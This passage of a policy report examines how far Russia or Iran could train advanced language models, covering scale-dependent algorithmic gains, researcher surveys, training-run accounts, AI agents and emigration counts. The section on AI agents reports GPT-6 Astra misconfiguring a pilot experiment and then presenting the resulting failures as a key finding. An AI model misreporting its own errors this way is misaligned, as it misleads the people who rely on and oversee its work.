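On a graph with logarithmic axes, each of these is a straight line sloping down, and the horizontal distance between the lines is the compute that the better method saves. If the lines were parallel, the Transformer would save the same factor at every scale. But its line is steeper, so the distance grows. Setting the two losses equal gives the saving at each level of compute:

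saving ≈ 0.0000094 × C^0.39

C here is the compute of the Transformer. Every tenfold increase in it multiplies the saving by about 2.4.

| Transformer's training compute | Compute an LSTM needs for the same loss |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ FLOP | 6 times as much |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP | 37 times as much |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 220 times as much |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 1,300 times as much |

Most other changes don't have this effect. When Gundlach and colleagues removed four post-2017 improvements from their Transformer, the exponent fell only from 0.093 to 0.089.

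Gundlach and colleagues identify one more gain that depends on scale. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published a rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more training text, and in 2022 DeepMind's "Chinchilla" study corrected it in favour of more text. By their formula, the correction barely reduces the compute needed at 10²⁰ FLOP but reduces it 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the level they use for 2023. At that level, they estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold since the LSTM, and the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total may be only about 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over a decade.

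The large numbers are extrapolations. The LSTM runs stopped at around 10¹⁷ FLOP, and Epoch AI objects that Gundlach and colleagues extend the results across about five further orders of magnitude. A 25% change in the difference between the exponents moves the total from 3,360 to anywhere between 485 and 35,860. Gundlach and colleagues also used a fixed LSTM design with limited tuning, and a better design might have a steeper slope. The direction of the effect seems well supported, since the gap widens within the experiments, but its size at the frontier is uncertain.

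If new methods save more at larger scales, they favor whoever spends the most. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers at the frontier have become tens of thousands of times more efficient, while small developers' efficiency gains have been about as large as their gains from better hardware. Large developers are not necessarily thousands of times more efficient than everyone else now, because the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule are public and any state program starts with them. Measured progress also depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger modern models appears to gain 63% in efficiency a year when compared with an LSTM, but nothing when compared with an ordinary modern Transformer.

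A smaller developer would probably gain less from the next such method. If a leading company found one that cut the compute needed tenfold at 10²⁶ FLOP, and its advantage grew with scale as the Transformer's did over the LSTM, the same method would cut compute only about 2.6-fold for a state limited to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A forecaster who assumed the full tenfold saving would overstate the state's gain by a factor of about four, even if its engineers had copied the method perfectly.

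The state would also have trouble finding the method by itself. An improvement that helps at large scale can look trivial, or even harmful, in the small trial runs that developers use to choose methods. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* adds that such a method is easier to recognize with more compute, because even a clumsy version then beats a well-tuned older one. A program with few chips therefore needs better judgement than a program with many to make the same discovery, or it has to learn of the method from people who have seen it work at scale.

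Gains can also shrink with scale. Forethought cites research in which filtering the training data helps small runs but becomes counterproductive with enough compute. In other work it cites, estimates of the compute saved by mixtures of experts include 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and 20-fold at 10²⁰, with savings that grow with compute, whereas Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant factor of two. Reinforcement learning, which produced the recent reasoning models, probably also yields larger gains at scale, because a model has to solve some problems by itself before it can learn from its successes. Forethought regards the evidence on this as only suggestive.

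### What reaches a state far below the frontier

Estimates of yearly progress mostly ignore scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for 179 models. They then modelled the score as

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where k is the return to compute and a rising b stands for better methods. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, but the range runs from no fall at all to fiftyfold. Most of that uncertainty comes from k, which they estimated from three families of Meta's Llama models. Ho and colleagues say that the requirement might fall faster at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹, which would mean that k itself changes. They had too little data to test this, so they assumed the same rate at every scale.

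*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* explains that effective compute is a workable concept only if a better method reduces the compute needed by the same factor for everyone. Otherwise, researchers can't use what they learn by adding compute to predict what better methods would achieve. Drawing on experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the paper estimates progress in pretraining at 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale and 1.5-fold at small scale.

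For the 33-fold gap in the earlier example, the catch-up formula gives a wait of 3.2 years at a threefold yearly rate, 3.8 years at 2.5-fold and 8.6 years at 1.5-fold. The slowest rate is too pessimistic for Russia or Iran, because "small scale" in these experiments means a tiny fraction of what a national program could afford. A run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP is over 200 times the level that Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023. A state program on that scale would get most of the known gains and would mainly miss those from methods that help only at scales beyond its budget. The rates also leave out post-training and most of the progress in data, which may be the easiest kind for a poorer developer to copy.

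The effect of inexperience is harder to estimate. The ten major developers have a median compute factor of a little under ten relative to the pool of small developers. If a state's developers performed at the level of that pool, the same formula would add about two years to the wait, somewhat more than wasting four fifths of the compute would add. This is only a rough order-of-magnitude estimate, because developer effects reflect more than experience.

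Nobody has measured the handicap for Russia or Iran. Mertens and colleagues estimate separate effects only for US and Chinese companies, and their check that varies which developers count as major adds IBM, Mistral and Tencent. Any Russian or Iranian models in the data would be in the pools of other developers. Adding a country's best-known model to the regression wouldn't help much, because efficiency varies 41-fold among models from one company. If that spread is roughly bell-shaped, a single model gives its developer's efficiency only to within a factor of about 17 in either direction. Narrowing that to a factor of two would take around 16 models with known training compute.

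## What model builders report: surveys and accounts of training runs

People who build models can describe what held them up, either in surveys or in logs they keep during training. These accounts are more direct evidence than comparisons of finished models, which cannot separate the effect of a team's experience from the effects of data, teacher models and preparation for benchmarks. Companies choose which accounts to publish, and people remember their own work favorably, but the accounts show where an inexperienced team loses time and compute.

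### Surveys of researchers in the United States and Russia

In 2022 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, asked US researchers what limited their work. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports that CSET collected addresses for 27,172 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences, and for 3,894 people with AI jobs in industry. Of these, 410 completed the survey and another 123 answered part of it, together under 2% of the list. Two thirds of those who completed it worked at universities.

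In the survey, 90% of respondents said specialised knowledge, talent or skills were very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project. Only 52% said the same of large amounts of compute, and 51% of unique data. If their budget doubled, 52% would first hire researchers or engineers, and about a fifth would first buy compute. Respondents also rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of researchers or data than for lack of compute, and 43% had not rejected any project for lack of compute in the previous two years.

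These answers are weak evidence about large training runs, because very few respondents had done one. Gelles and colleagues had to merge their two highest categories of compute use, 50,001 to 500,000 chip-hours and anything above that, because so few people were in them. SmolLM3's main run would fall in the lower category and Olmo 3's, at up to 1.2 million chip-hours, in the higher one, and neither is a frontier model. The heaviest users of compute were also the most worried about getting enough of it. People with few chips tend to pick projects that need few, and one respondent described doing this on purpose. Respondents may also have overrated the importance of talent, since they were researchers rating people like themselves.

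Gelles and colleagues acknowledge that compute constrains work on large general-purpose models, but they consider this a concern for a small minority of researchers. CSET concludes in its summary that restricting compute abroad may hold back some types of AI research more than others. A state cut off from chips could therefore keep a productive research community and still be unable to train a large model.

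The nearest Russian equivalent, *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (Rudnik, Abashkin and colleagues, 2025), mostly covers organisations that use AI. Researchers at HSE University in Moscow processed over 2,300 questionnaires from June and July 2024. About 2,000 came from users of AI, and fewer than 5% of the organisations did any AI research and development themselves. The information and communications sector is the closest the data comes to a sample of developers. The financial sector is also relevant because Sber is a bank.

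| Problem reported by organisations that use AI | All sectors | Information and communications | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty hiring AI specialists | 49.9% | 70.3% | 63.4% |
| Staff lack the skills to develop or use AI | 39.1% | 28.6% | 44.6% |
| Not enough money to attract qualified people | 37.6% | 52.4% | 18.3% |

Financial firms mostly have the money but still struggle to hire, which suggests that Russia has too few specialists at any salary these firms are willing to pay. Technology firms report both a lack of money and difficulty hiring. Their current staff lack skills less often than staff elsewhere, so the difficulty seems to be in expanding teams that are already competent.

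Across all sectors, the most common complaint was high cost (63.6%), while 38.5% cited too little data and 34.7% cited inadequate computing infrastructure. The list of barriers did not include sanctions or advanced chips, so complaints about cost may partly reflect them. Only 14% of these organisations' spending on AI equipment went to Russian-made machines, which leaves them exposed to foreign suppliers.

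Large teams of AI specialists are rare. Only about a quarter of the surveyed organisations that used AI employed any specialists. Of those, more than half had one or two, and 1.4%, or roughly seven organisations, had 100 or more. Russian universities graduated 3,800 people from dedicated AI programmes in 2023, but graduates have usually not trained a large model. Text processing received 4.4% of the surveyed organisations' AI research spending that year. This figure probably understates the work on language models. Rudnik and colleagues think that some large text projects appear under another heading, and standard definitions of research exclude much ordinary software development.

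### Why reading may not be enough

If specialists are hard to hire, a state might try to train its own from published papers. How well this works depends on how much of the skill people can write down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term tacit knowledge for the part that people can't put into words, and sociologists have since studied how it affects attempts to copy a technology.

Harry Collins studied British laboratories trying to build a new kind of gas laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. In *The TEA Set* (1974), he found that no laboratory got the laser working from written sources alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser, and help from someone who had only read about it was not enough. For example, a particular wire had to be short. Some early builders got this right by copying the layout of a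 working laser, but they didn't know the length mattered, so they could not have warned anyone about it.

In a later case, the experts were Russian. For about twenty years, a group at Moscow State University reported that sapphire crystals kept vibrating far longer than Western laboratories had been able to measure. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), Collins describes how a team in Glasgow finally reproduced the result after the two groups exchanged visits. A Moscow physicist showed them, among other things, how to grease the thread that held the crystal. Collins lists several reasons why such knowledge is not written down. Experts may keep it secret, or not realise which details a reader lacks. They may be able to demonstrate something but not describe it, or do the right thing without knowing that it matters.

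Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi took the argument furthest in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They interviewed designers at the US weapons laboratories, who relied on computer simulations and on judgement about when to trust them. New designers acquired this judgement over years of working beside experienced ones. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if all the designers retired without successors, the world could partly lose the ability to make nuclear weapons, even if the documents survived.

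They also argued from history that if information were all that mattered, later bomb projects should have gone faster than the first, which took a little over three years. Britain took nearly six, from its decision to build a bomb in January 1947 to its first test in October 1952, even though some of its scientists had worked on the American project. But post-war Britain had far less money and industry to spare than the wartime United States, which weakens the comparison.

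The Soviet bomb is the best counterexample. Soviet spies passed along about 10,000 pages of technical material from the American project, including plans for a uranium plant. Two of them, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, independently supplied the design of the plutonium bomb, so Soviet scientists could check one version against the other. The US government also published a general account of the project in August 1945, which Soviet engineers used as a checklist of problems to solve. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was a copy of the American one. Without spying, the Soviet Union would probably have needed a few more years to build a bomb.

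Documents evidently can save a lot of time, but the Soviet Union also had excellent physicists and an enormous industrial programme to put the documents to use. Capable people learned from the papers which approach worked, so they could skip others. An AI program with good engineers could benefit similarly from a stolen or published training recipe, but a program without them would gain less from it.

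In one respect, AI is also easier to copy than lasers or bombs. A laboratory has to rebuild a laser by hand, but anyone can copy training code exactly, including details whose importance the programmer never noticed. However, the copy only works as intended on similar hardware, so a team that has to use Chinese chips, or a mix of whatever chips it can get, must change the code and may lose some of those details.

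### Inside a training run

Published accounts of training runs can show which parts of the work depended on experience. Meta released an early one for OPT-175B, a 2022 model meant to match GPT-3, publishing the engineers' logbook as well as a paper. The run took about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP by the usual rule for estimating training compute.

A newer example, especially relevant to sanctioned states, comes from Huawei, a Chinese technology company that is under US export restrictions and makes its own AI chips, called Ascend. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes how the company used 8,192 of these chips to train a model with 135 billion parameters on 13.2 trillion tokens. The training took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, over fifty times as much as OPT-175B and more than three times the budget of the hypothetical state program in the earlier catch-up example. Huawei sells the chips and so has an interest in making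 training on them look easy, but its paper is specific enough to be useful to other engineers.

**Choosing the settings.** Huawei scored its candidate training text for qualities such as cleanliness and educational value, then tested the scores on a model with 2.6 billion parameters. The model needed 1.6 times as many tokens of low-scoring text to reach the same performance. If that ratio held for the full model, training it on low-scoring text would have taken about 21 trillion tokens instead of 13.2 trillion. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports that Huawei chose the settings for a later mixture-of-experts model by simulating the system, which reduced the number of expensive experiments on real chips.

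Small trials can mislead, since some methods help only at large scale and others only at small scale. Huawei published its final choices in detail, including how the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) fell from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ during the first 7.4 trillion tokens. Another team can copy these numbers if it trains a similar model, but otherwise it has to judge which of them still apply.

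Meta trained OPT-175B on 992 Nvidia chips in 124 machines. Over two months, hardware failures led its engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times and to take machines out of service more than 100 times. Two years later, Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 newer chips. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Software handled all but three without significant intervention by engineers.

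Meta had turned much of its engineers' experience into software that detected faults and restarted jobs. A state can obtain similar software and would need it less on a smaller run. At Llama 3's failure rate per chip, a run on 1,024 chips would stop about every two days. Smuggled or second-hand chips might well fail more often, and their owners can't ask the manufacturer for help.

Huawei spread the layers of its model over groups of chips, which passed data along like an assembly line, so some chips sat idle while others worked, even when none had failed. At first this idle time came to 30.45% by the measure Huawei used. Its engineers reordered the work and cut this to 6.8%, which by itself should yield at least a fifth more training from the same chips. They also used an operation written specially for Ascend chips to handle long texts efficiently. Overall, they reached more than 50% of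 the hardware's peak speed.

The mixture-of-experts model reached only 30%, on about 6,000 chips. Such models have to send each token to the chips that hold the right sub-networks, which takes time. After changing the type of model, the same company needed about two thirds more chip time for each operation on the same make of chip, so experience with one design only partly carries over to the next.

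**Handling loss spikes.** During training, the loss normally falls smoothly. Sometimes it jumps, and the model may recover within minutes or not at all. When this happened to OPT-175B, Meta's engineers had to work out what to do during the run. They went back to a saved copy of the model, lowered the learning rate and tried again. They noticed that the spikes coincided with trouble in a scaling factor that keeps very small numbers from being rounded to zero, so they began restarting from points where that factor looked healthy. They also switched to a simpler optimizer mid-run, but the model stopped improving, so they switched back.

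By 2025 Huawei could publish a remedy. Each layer of a Transformer adds its output to a running total, and in a model with 94 layers, small fluctuations can build up until they disrupt training. Huawei's engineers rescaled every layer's output before adding it to the total:

new total = old total + Norm(γ, layer output), with γ starting at c ÷ √L

Here Norm brings the output to a standard size and multiplies it by γ, which training can then adjust. L is the number of layers, and c is the typical size of the layer's output at the start of training, which Huawei set at 0.283 for one kind of layer and 0.432 for the other. With 94 layers, γ therefore starts at about 0.03 or 0.045, so no layer can change the total much early in training. The engineers also started the model with very small random parameters. Huawei reports that the two changes eliminated loss spikes in the final run.

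That is real progress in explaining a skill that Meta's engineers had to improvise. Another team can adapt the formula by counting its own model's layers and measuring c. But the remedy suits a particular kind of model, and Huawei developed it after years of practice. The company had already trained PanGu-α, a much less compute-intensive model, on Ascend chips in 2021.

**Finding silent bugs.** Some errors never stop a training run or cause a visible spike in the loss. Hugging Face had one while training SmolLM3. To train the model faster, it used tensor parallelism, which splits each layer's parameters between several chips. Each chip should start with different random values, but *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025) explains that all the chips received the same random seed, the number that determines those values. The program ran, and the loss fell. After a trillion tokens, the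 team saw that the model was doing worse than it should, traced the problem to the seeds, and restarted training from the beginning.

The team fixed the mistake by adding each chip's number to the seed, which takes one line of code. The lost trillion tokens were about an eleventh of the full run, or some 25,000 chip-hours, worth around $50,000 at the price Ettinger and colleagues assume for Olmo. The team could find the mistake only because it knew roughly how good the model should have been by then. A first-time team would have had less to compare its model with, and might have finished the run and blamed its data.

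The same project kept slowing down because the program feeding text to the model was building an index that grew with every step. This at first looked like a storage problem, and the engineers found the cause only after moving the data onto local disks did not help. They replaced the program with an older, well-tested one.

Papers usually leave out such episodes. Hugging Face warns that published reports show only what worked and make each choice look obvious. Lewis Tunstall, who co-wrote the playbook, says in the abstract of the lecture *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs* that most of the decisions that matter never make it into the final paper. Hugging Face has now written many of them down, so experience gives less of an advantage than it did in 2022.

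| Task | What a newcomer can now read | What still takes experience |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing settings | Complete schedules and methods for small trials | Judging which small results will hold at full size |
| Keeping chips running | Open training code and recovery procedures | Diagnosing an unfamiliar cluster or unusual chips |
| Handling loss spikes | Model designs that make spikes less likely | Deciding whether to wait, restart or change the settings |
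| Finding silent bugs | Known bugs and their fixes | Suspecting that a model which seems fine should be better |

### Recipes, recruits and teacher models

A state that has never trained a large model can acquire the missing knowledge most cheaply by downloading it. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* release includes the model's architecture, the exact mixtures of training text and the method for turning it into a reasoning model, all based on public data and code. Hugging Face's playbook also explains how to choose a starting design, test changes one at a time and estimate what the tests will cost.

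The *Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a free manual from the same company, covers larger clusters. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the manual took over six months to develop and draws on more than 4,000 experiments with up to 512 chips. Engineers in Russia or Iran can read all this as easily as anyone else, and no government can withdraw it now that it is public.

These recipes are for models well below the frontier. SmolLM3 is a small model that supports six European languages, not including Russian. The manual's 512 chips are a sixteenth of the number Huawei used for Pangu Ultra. Huawei's papers describe larger runs, but the company offers the model and training system only to commercial customers. If a sanctioned state bought Ascend chips in quantity, Huawei might still supply working software and engineers, as vendors of complicated machinery do. The state would then depend on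 both Huawei and China being willing to provide that help.

A state can also hire experienced people. The studies of lasers and sapphire suggest that one such person can solve a problem that years of reading did not. Since a state may need only a few of them, the movement of a few experts matters more than in most industries. Total numbers of programmers can also be misleading, because a country could lose thousands and keep the dozen who matter, or the reverse.

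Sanctioned states are badly placed to recruit from abroad. A specialist who moves to Moscow or Tehran risks legal trouble and a damaged career, and HSE's figures suggest that Russian technology firms often can't pay enough to attract even domestic specialists. More realistic sources are returning citizens, remote consultants and engineers from friendly countries, above all China. The Glasgow team's experience suggests that even a short visit could be useful.

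Distillation reduces the know-how a team needs, because the team can copy a stronger model's reasoning instead of working out how to teach its own model to reason. DeepSeek compared the two approaches in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), starting with an open 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The model scored 47% on a difficult school mathematics competition after extensive reinforcement learning, and 73% when it was instead trained on about 800,000 examples prepared with the help of the much larger R1.

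DeepSeek was already one of the most skilled developers in the world, so its own attempt at reinforcement learning was presumably competent. An inexperienced team would probably gain even more from imitation. Russia and Iran can do this without anyone's permission because the weights of R1 and many later models are public. They could also collect answers from closed models through intermediaries, although the companies that run them try to detect this and close the accounts.

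The student model's abilities, however, depend on the teacher's. A team that imitates R1 learns how to prepare examples and fine-tune a model, but it gets little practice at building R1 itself, so it will need another teacher for the next advance. Distillation also helps much less with pretraining, which costs the most and is where many of the least visible mistakes occur. These limits matter a great deal to a state that wants to keep up after the supply of open models ends, though they may not matter to one that wants a good assistant.

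### Can AI agents supply the experience?

The newest way to acquire know-how is to run an AI agent that writes and debugs training code, as the leading companies already do on a large scale. According to the newsletter *moving faster than policy*, Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that its engineers shipped eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic also said that Claude was still worse than people at choosing which problems to work on. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, tried OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release and described it as one of a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers". The reviewers were enthusiastic users, but they had tried the model on many practical tasks.

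In a pilot for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), the evaluation group METR gave participants eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. It randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so the better agent alone made them about 1.8 times as fast.

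The task resembles Huawei's work on idle chips in that a clock shows whether a change has helped. Agents generally do well on such problems because they can try many changes and keep the ones that work. Build Fast with AI's *ai news today august 24 2026* (2026) describes a bigger test of this type, in which Prime Intellect let 18 models work on their own to improve the optimizer for a small language model. The results varied widely across the 153 runs. The summary cautions that most research lacks such a clear score and quick feedback.

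Much of the experience in the training accounts is in noticing problems that no score makes obvious. Agents have done worse at this. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly and graded the results by the standards used for employees. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended tasks that call for judgement. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

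Assigned a small pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on their output so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. By contrast, when SmolLM3 fell behind, Hugging Face's engineers suspected their own code before they drew conclusions about the model. A team that relied on an agent like GPT-6 Astra and had nobody to question its findings could waste an entire training run.

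The problem persisted in the next versions. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's work tasks in November and found that none met the employee standard. The six included the two top models on Epoch AI's general capabilities index, so a high score on that index does not mean that an agent can do such work unsupervised.

These tasks come from a research organisation and include graphic design, so they are only a rough guide to training a language model. Early results from InnovationEval, a more closely related benchmark, point the same way, and *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) answers no on the basis of them. But *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports fast progress on skills that AI research requires, and warns that these skills are becoming harder to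 measure. Because progress is fast, an assessment from late 2026 could be out of date within months.

A state program also needs much less from an agent than a frontier company does, because it mostly has to reproduce known methods. Agents have probably been trained on the manuals that describe those methods. Now that Hugging Face has published its seed bug, for example, a current agent may well check for it without being asked. Agents should therefore be most helpful with problems that someone has already solved and written up. They could let three mediocre engineers do work that used to require ten, and perhaps do it better, provided that at least one of them can tell when the agent has reached a false conclusion.

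Access to AI agents is less certain than access to manuals. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and had switched it off by June 12. Louie recounts in *Claude Fable 5 Arrived, Then the US Government Took It Offline* that the US Commerce Department had issued an order that, by Anthropic's account, barred all foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic saw no way to comply without cutting off everyone. A day earlier, the company had apologised for and removed a safeguard that could make the model perform worse on some machine-learning work.

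Later versions are available again, but the episode shows two ways to deny a rival this kind of help. A government can block access, or a company can quietly make the help worse. Worse help would be particularly damaging to an inexperienced team, which might not notice. Russian and Iranian developers who reach American models through resellers and false accounts face both risks, and they also expose their code and plans to the company that runs the model.

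The safer choice for them is to run an open-weight agent on their own hardware. Open models trail the best closed ones by about four months on average, so agents as capable as Fable 5 should be available to any state that can run them. But chips that serve an agent can't be used for training, and losing them would matter much more to a program with a few thousand chips than to a company with hundreds of thousands.

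Agents are likely to help states reach a fixed level of capability sooner, because they make existing knowledge easier to apply and reduce the number of experts a program needs. They help less with matching the frontier, because the leading companies use stronger agents, have more chips to run them on, and employ the people best able to catch the agents' mistakes.

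## Counting the researchers who left Russia and Iran

Manuals, open models and AI agents can supply much of what an inexperienced team lacks. For the rest, a state needs people who have already trained a large model, and both Russia and Iran have been losing skilled people for years. Russia's losses jumped after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Officials, journalists and academics have since tried to count the people who left. Their totals range from 270 to 100,000, mostly because they counted different groups. There seems to be no published count of AI researchers leaving either country, let alone of people who can lead a large training run, so any estimate has to rely on counts of much larger groups.

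### Programmers

The best-known figure comes from Russia's minister for digital development, Maksut Shadayev, who said in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists were abroad and that up to 10% of IT companies' employees had left and not come back. According to The Moscow Times' *Moscow Says 100K IT Specialists Have Left Russia This Year* (2022), he also said that 80% of those who left still worked remotely for Russian companies. If so, only about 20,000 of them had stopped working for Russian companies.

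Shadayev gave no method for his figure, and "IT specialist" includes many people who have never worked on AI. He also had a reason to stress the 80%, since he was arguing against strict limits on remote work. Remote work does matter, though, because an engineer in Armenia can restart a training job on a Moscow cluster about as easily as one who lives nearby, if the employer allows it, which a program with military uses probably would not.

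Wachs (2022), in *Digital Traces of Brain Drain*, followed individual programmers, starting from a census of about 1.1 million people. Each had made at least 100 commits (code contributions) in 2019 and 2020 to public projects on GitHub, the largest site for open-source software. In February 2021, 15,543 of them listed a location in Russia. Wachs checked their profiles again in June and November 2022, and did the same for developers in ten other countries of central and eastern Europe.

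| Profile in November 2022 | Russia | Ten comparison countries |
|---|---|---|
| Lists a new country | 11.1% | 2.8% |
| Lists no location, or an invalid one | 13.2% | 2.4% |
| No longer exists | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| All three | 27.8% | 7.8% |

If Russian developers would otherwise have moved at the regional rate, an extra 8.3% of them, or about 1,300 people, moved. The share of developers with a new country was 7.4% in June and rose to 11.1% after Russia began drafting men in September.

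These locations are whatever people type into their profiles. A freelancer in Moscow who fears losing foreign clients may type in another city, which inflates the count of departures. Someone who has left but not settled may delete the location, which lowers the count. Wachs could not tell how many of the people with hidden locations were still in Russia, so the estimated share of Russian and Belarusian developers who left is wide, at 11–30%. The first snapshot also dates from a year before the invasion, so some of the moves must have happened before it.

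The more useful result for AI is that the developers who left had been more active and better connected than those who stayed. Developers who listed a new country had made an average of 418 commits in 2019 and 2020, compared with 301 for those who still listed Russia. The medians were much closer, at 204 and 171, so a small number of very productive people account for much of the difference. Those who left made up 11.1% of the developers but had made 14% of the commits. They had shared projects with an average of 3.6 other Russian developers, compared with 1.4 for those who stayed, and they accounted for one in five of the group's links to developers abroad.

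Wachs then tested how much their departure broke up the Russian network, in which a link joins any two people who contributed to the same project. The measure is a normalised entropy:

H = −(1 ÷ log N) × Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

N is the number of developers, and pᵢ is the share of them in the i-th separate cluster. H is near 0 when almost everyone belongs to one large cluster and near 1 when the network has split into many small ones. Wachs removed the people who had left, calculated H, and then repeated this 1,000 times with random groups of the same size. Removing the actual leavers fragmented the network more than removing random groups did, by 5.6 standard deviations. This partly repeats the earlier finding, since removing well-connected people does more damage than removing random ones, but it also shows that a headcount understates what the network lost.

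By November 2022, only 28 of more than 28,000 developers elsewhere in the region had moved to Russia. Wachs's list of destinations shows that 20 came from Ukraine and 8 from Belarus. None came from the ten comparison countries, nine of which belong to the European Union. Russia was therefore losing experienced programmers and attracting almost none from its western neighbours to replace them.

Public code is an imperfect guide to AI teams, however. Engineers who train models at a company like Sber or Yandex, Russia's largest search company, mostly write private code. A very good engineer may have made fewer than 100 public commits and so be missing from the census.

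### Scientists

Scientists leave better records because their papers and profiles name the institution where they work. The simplest way to count those who left is to compare staff lists. *The great Russian brain drain* (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2023) compared the lists that leading universities had posted before and after the invasion and found at least 270 people who had left the country. Of these, 160 had worked at HSE University, 35 at St Petersburg State University and 32 at Skoltech, a technology institute founded in partnership with MIT.

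HSE's total probably reflects politics more than technology. A new rector had been replacing the faculty since 2021, and the university closed at least six departments in 18 months. One of the emigrants in the article, a philosopher, lost his job after criticising the war. The 32 people from Skoltech may matter more for AI, although that institute also works in other fields.

Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Haemorrhaging brains* (2024) reached a much larger total of 2,500 using ORCID, an international register in which researchers record their employers. About 130,000 scientists in the register worked at Russian institutions. The journalists found just over 600 who had taken a job abroad since 2022. They raised this to about 1,600 because people tend to wait a year before updating their profiles. Then they added 900 who had lost a Russian post, deleted their Russian employment or entered a new country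 without an employer.

The newspaper calls 2,500 a conservative estimate, but only the first 600 have a recorded new job abroad. Some of the 900 may still live in Russia and have deleted a sanctioned employer from their profiles to avoid trouble with foreign journals. But ORCID covers only 20–30% of researchers at places like HSE, so the total for all Russian scientists should be higher.

The same analysis appears to show that 30% of researchers in Russia who changed jobs in 2022 took their next job abroad, up from 10% before the war. The Moscow Times (2024) reported the 30% as the share of scholars registered with ORCID who had moved out of Russia that year, but that would be about 39,000 people, over fifteen times the newspaper's own total.

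The most systematic estimate comes from Lovakov (2025), in *The impact of Russia-Ukraine conflict on international migration of Russian‐affiliated researchers*. Lovakov, who works at HSE, used Scopus, a large database of academic publications, and treated a change in a researcher's most frequent country of affiliation as a move. The result is a net migration rate:

(arrivals − departures) ÷ number of active researchers

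From 2022 to 2024, Russia had a net loss of about 0.8% of its researchers a year. Physics and astronomy, computer science and mathematics were among the worst-hit fields. Most of the emigrants went to Germany, the United States and Switzerland, and more than before went to Armenia, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan.

Times Higher Education's *Russian brain drain eases but emigrants still most highly cited* describes an earlier study in which Russia's net outflow of scientists peaked at almost 9 per 1,000 researchers in 2000, then fell close to zero or reversed after 2010. The wartime rate of 8 per 1,000 is nearly as high as that peak. Over three years, it amounts to about 2.4% of active researchers. Even if computer science lost people at twice the average rate, it would lose under 5% of its researchers in that time.

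A net rate can also worsen without any Russian leaving, if fewer foreigners arrive or more of them go home. Novaya Gazeta Europe found that foreigners fell from 7% of the scholars working in Russia in 2021 to 2% in 2023, so they may account for much of the change. Either way, the loss matters for a national AI program, though foreign specialists may have been less willing to work on one.

Publication databases also record moves late, because a paper can appear a year or more after the work. They miss researchers who stop publishing when they move to industry, which is a serious gap for AI, where many of the best jobs are in companies. A researcher who left a Moscow university for a company in London and never published again would not be counted as a migrant.

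Stricter definitions of departure miss more emigrants. Ding (2026), in *Frontlines and faultlines*, collected publication records for 887,624 scholars in Russia and calls the study's migration estimate a conservative lower bound. The paper's formula counts scholars as departed only if none of their publications after 2014 lists a Russian institution. Read literally, this excludes someone who published from Moscow in 2018 and moved to Berlin in 2022, whom a count of wartime emigration should include.

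### The Academy's larger figures

Officials of the Russian Academy of Sciences have given numbers many times higher. The Moscow Times' *Exodus of Russian Researchers Grew Fivefold Since 2012* (2021) reports that the academy's chief scientific secretary, Nikolai Dolgushkin, put annual emigration at 14,000 in 2012 and almost 70,000 in 2020. Both figures predate the invasion, so they can't measure its effect.

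The Academy's figures can't refer only to scientists. Russia had 338,900 researchers in 2023, according to a July 2025 bulletin from HSE's statistics institute, so 70,000 departures a year would have left it with almost none in about five years. The official headcount fell by only 0.5% in 2023. The article describes the emigrants as scientists and "highly qualified specialists", and the second group presumably makes up most of the total. Novaya Gazeta Europe also notes that it is unclear how the Academy arrived at the figures.

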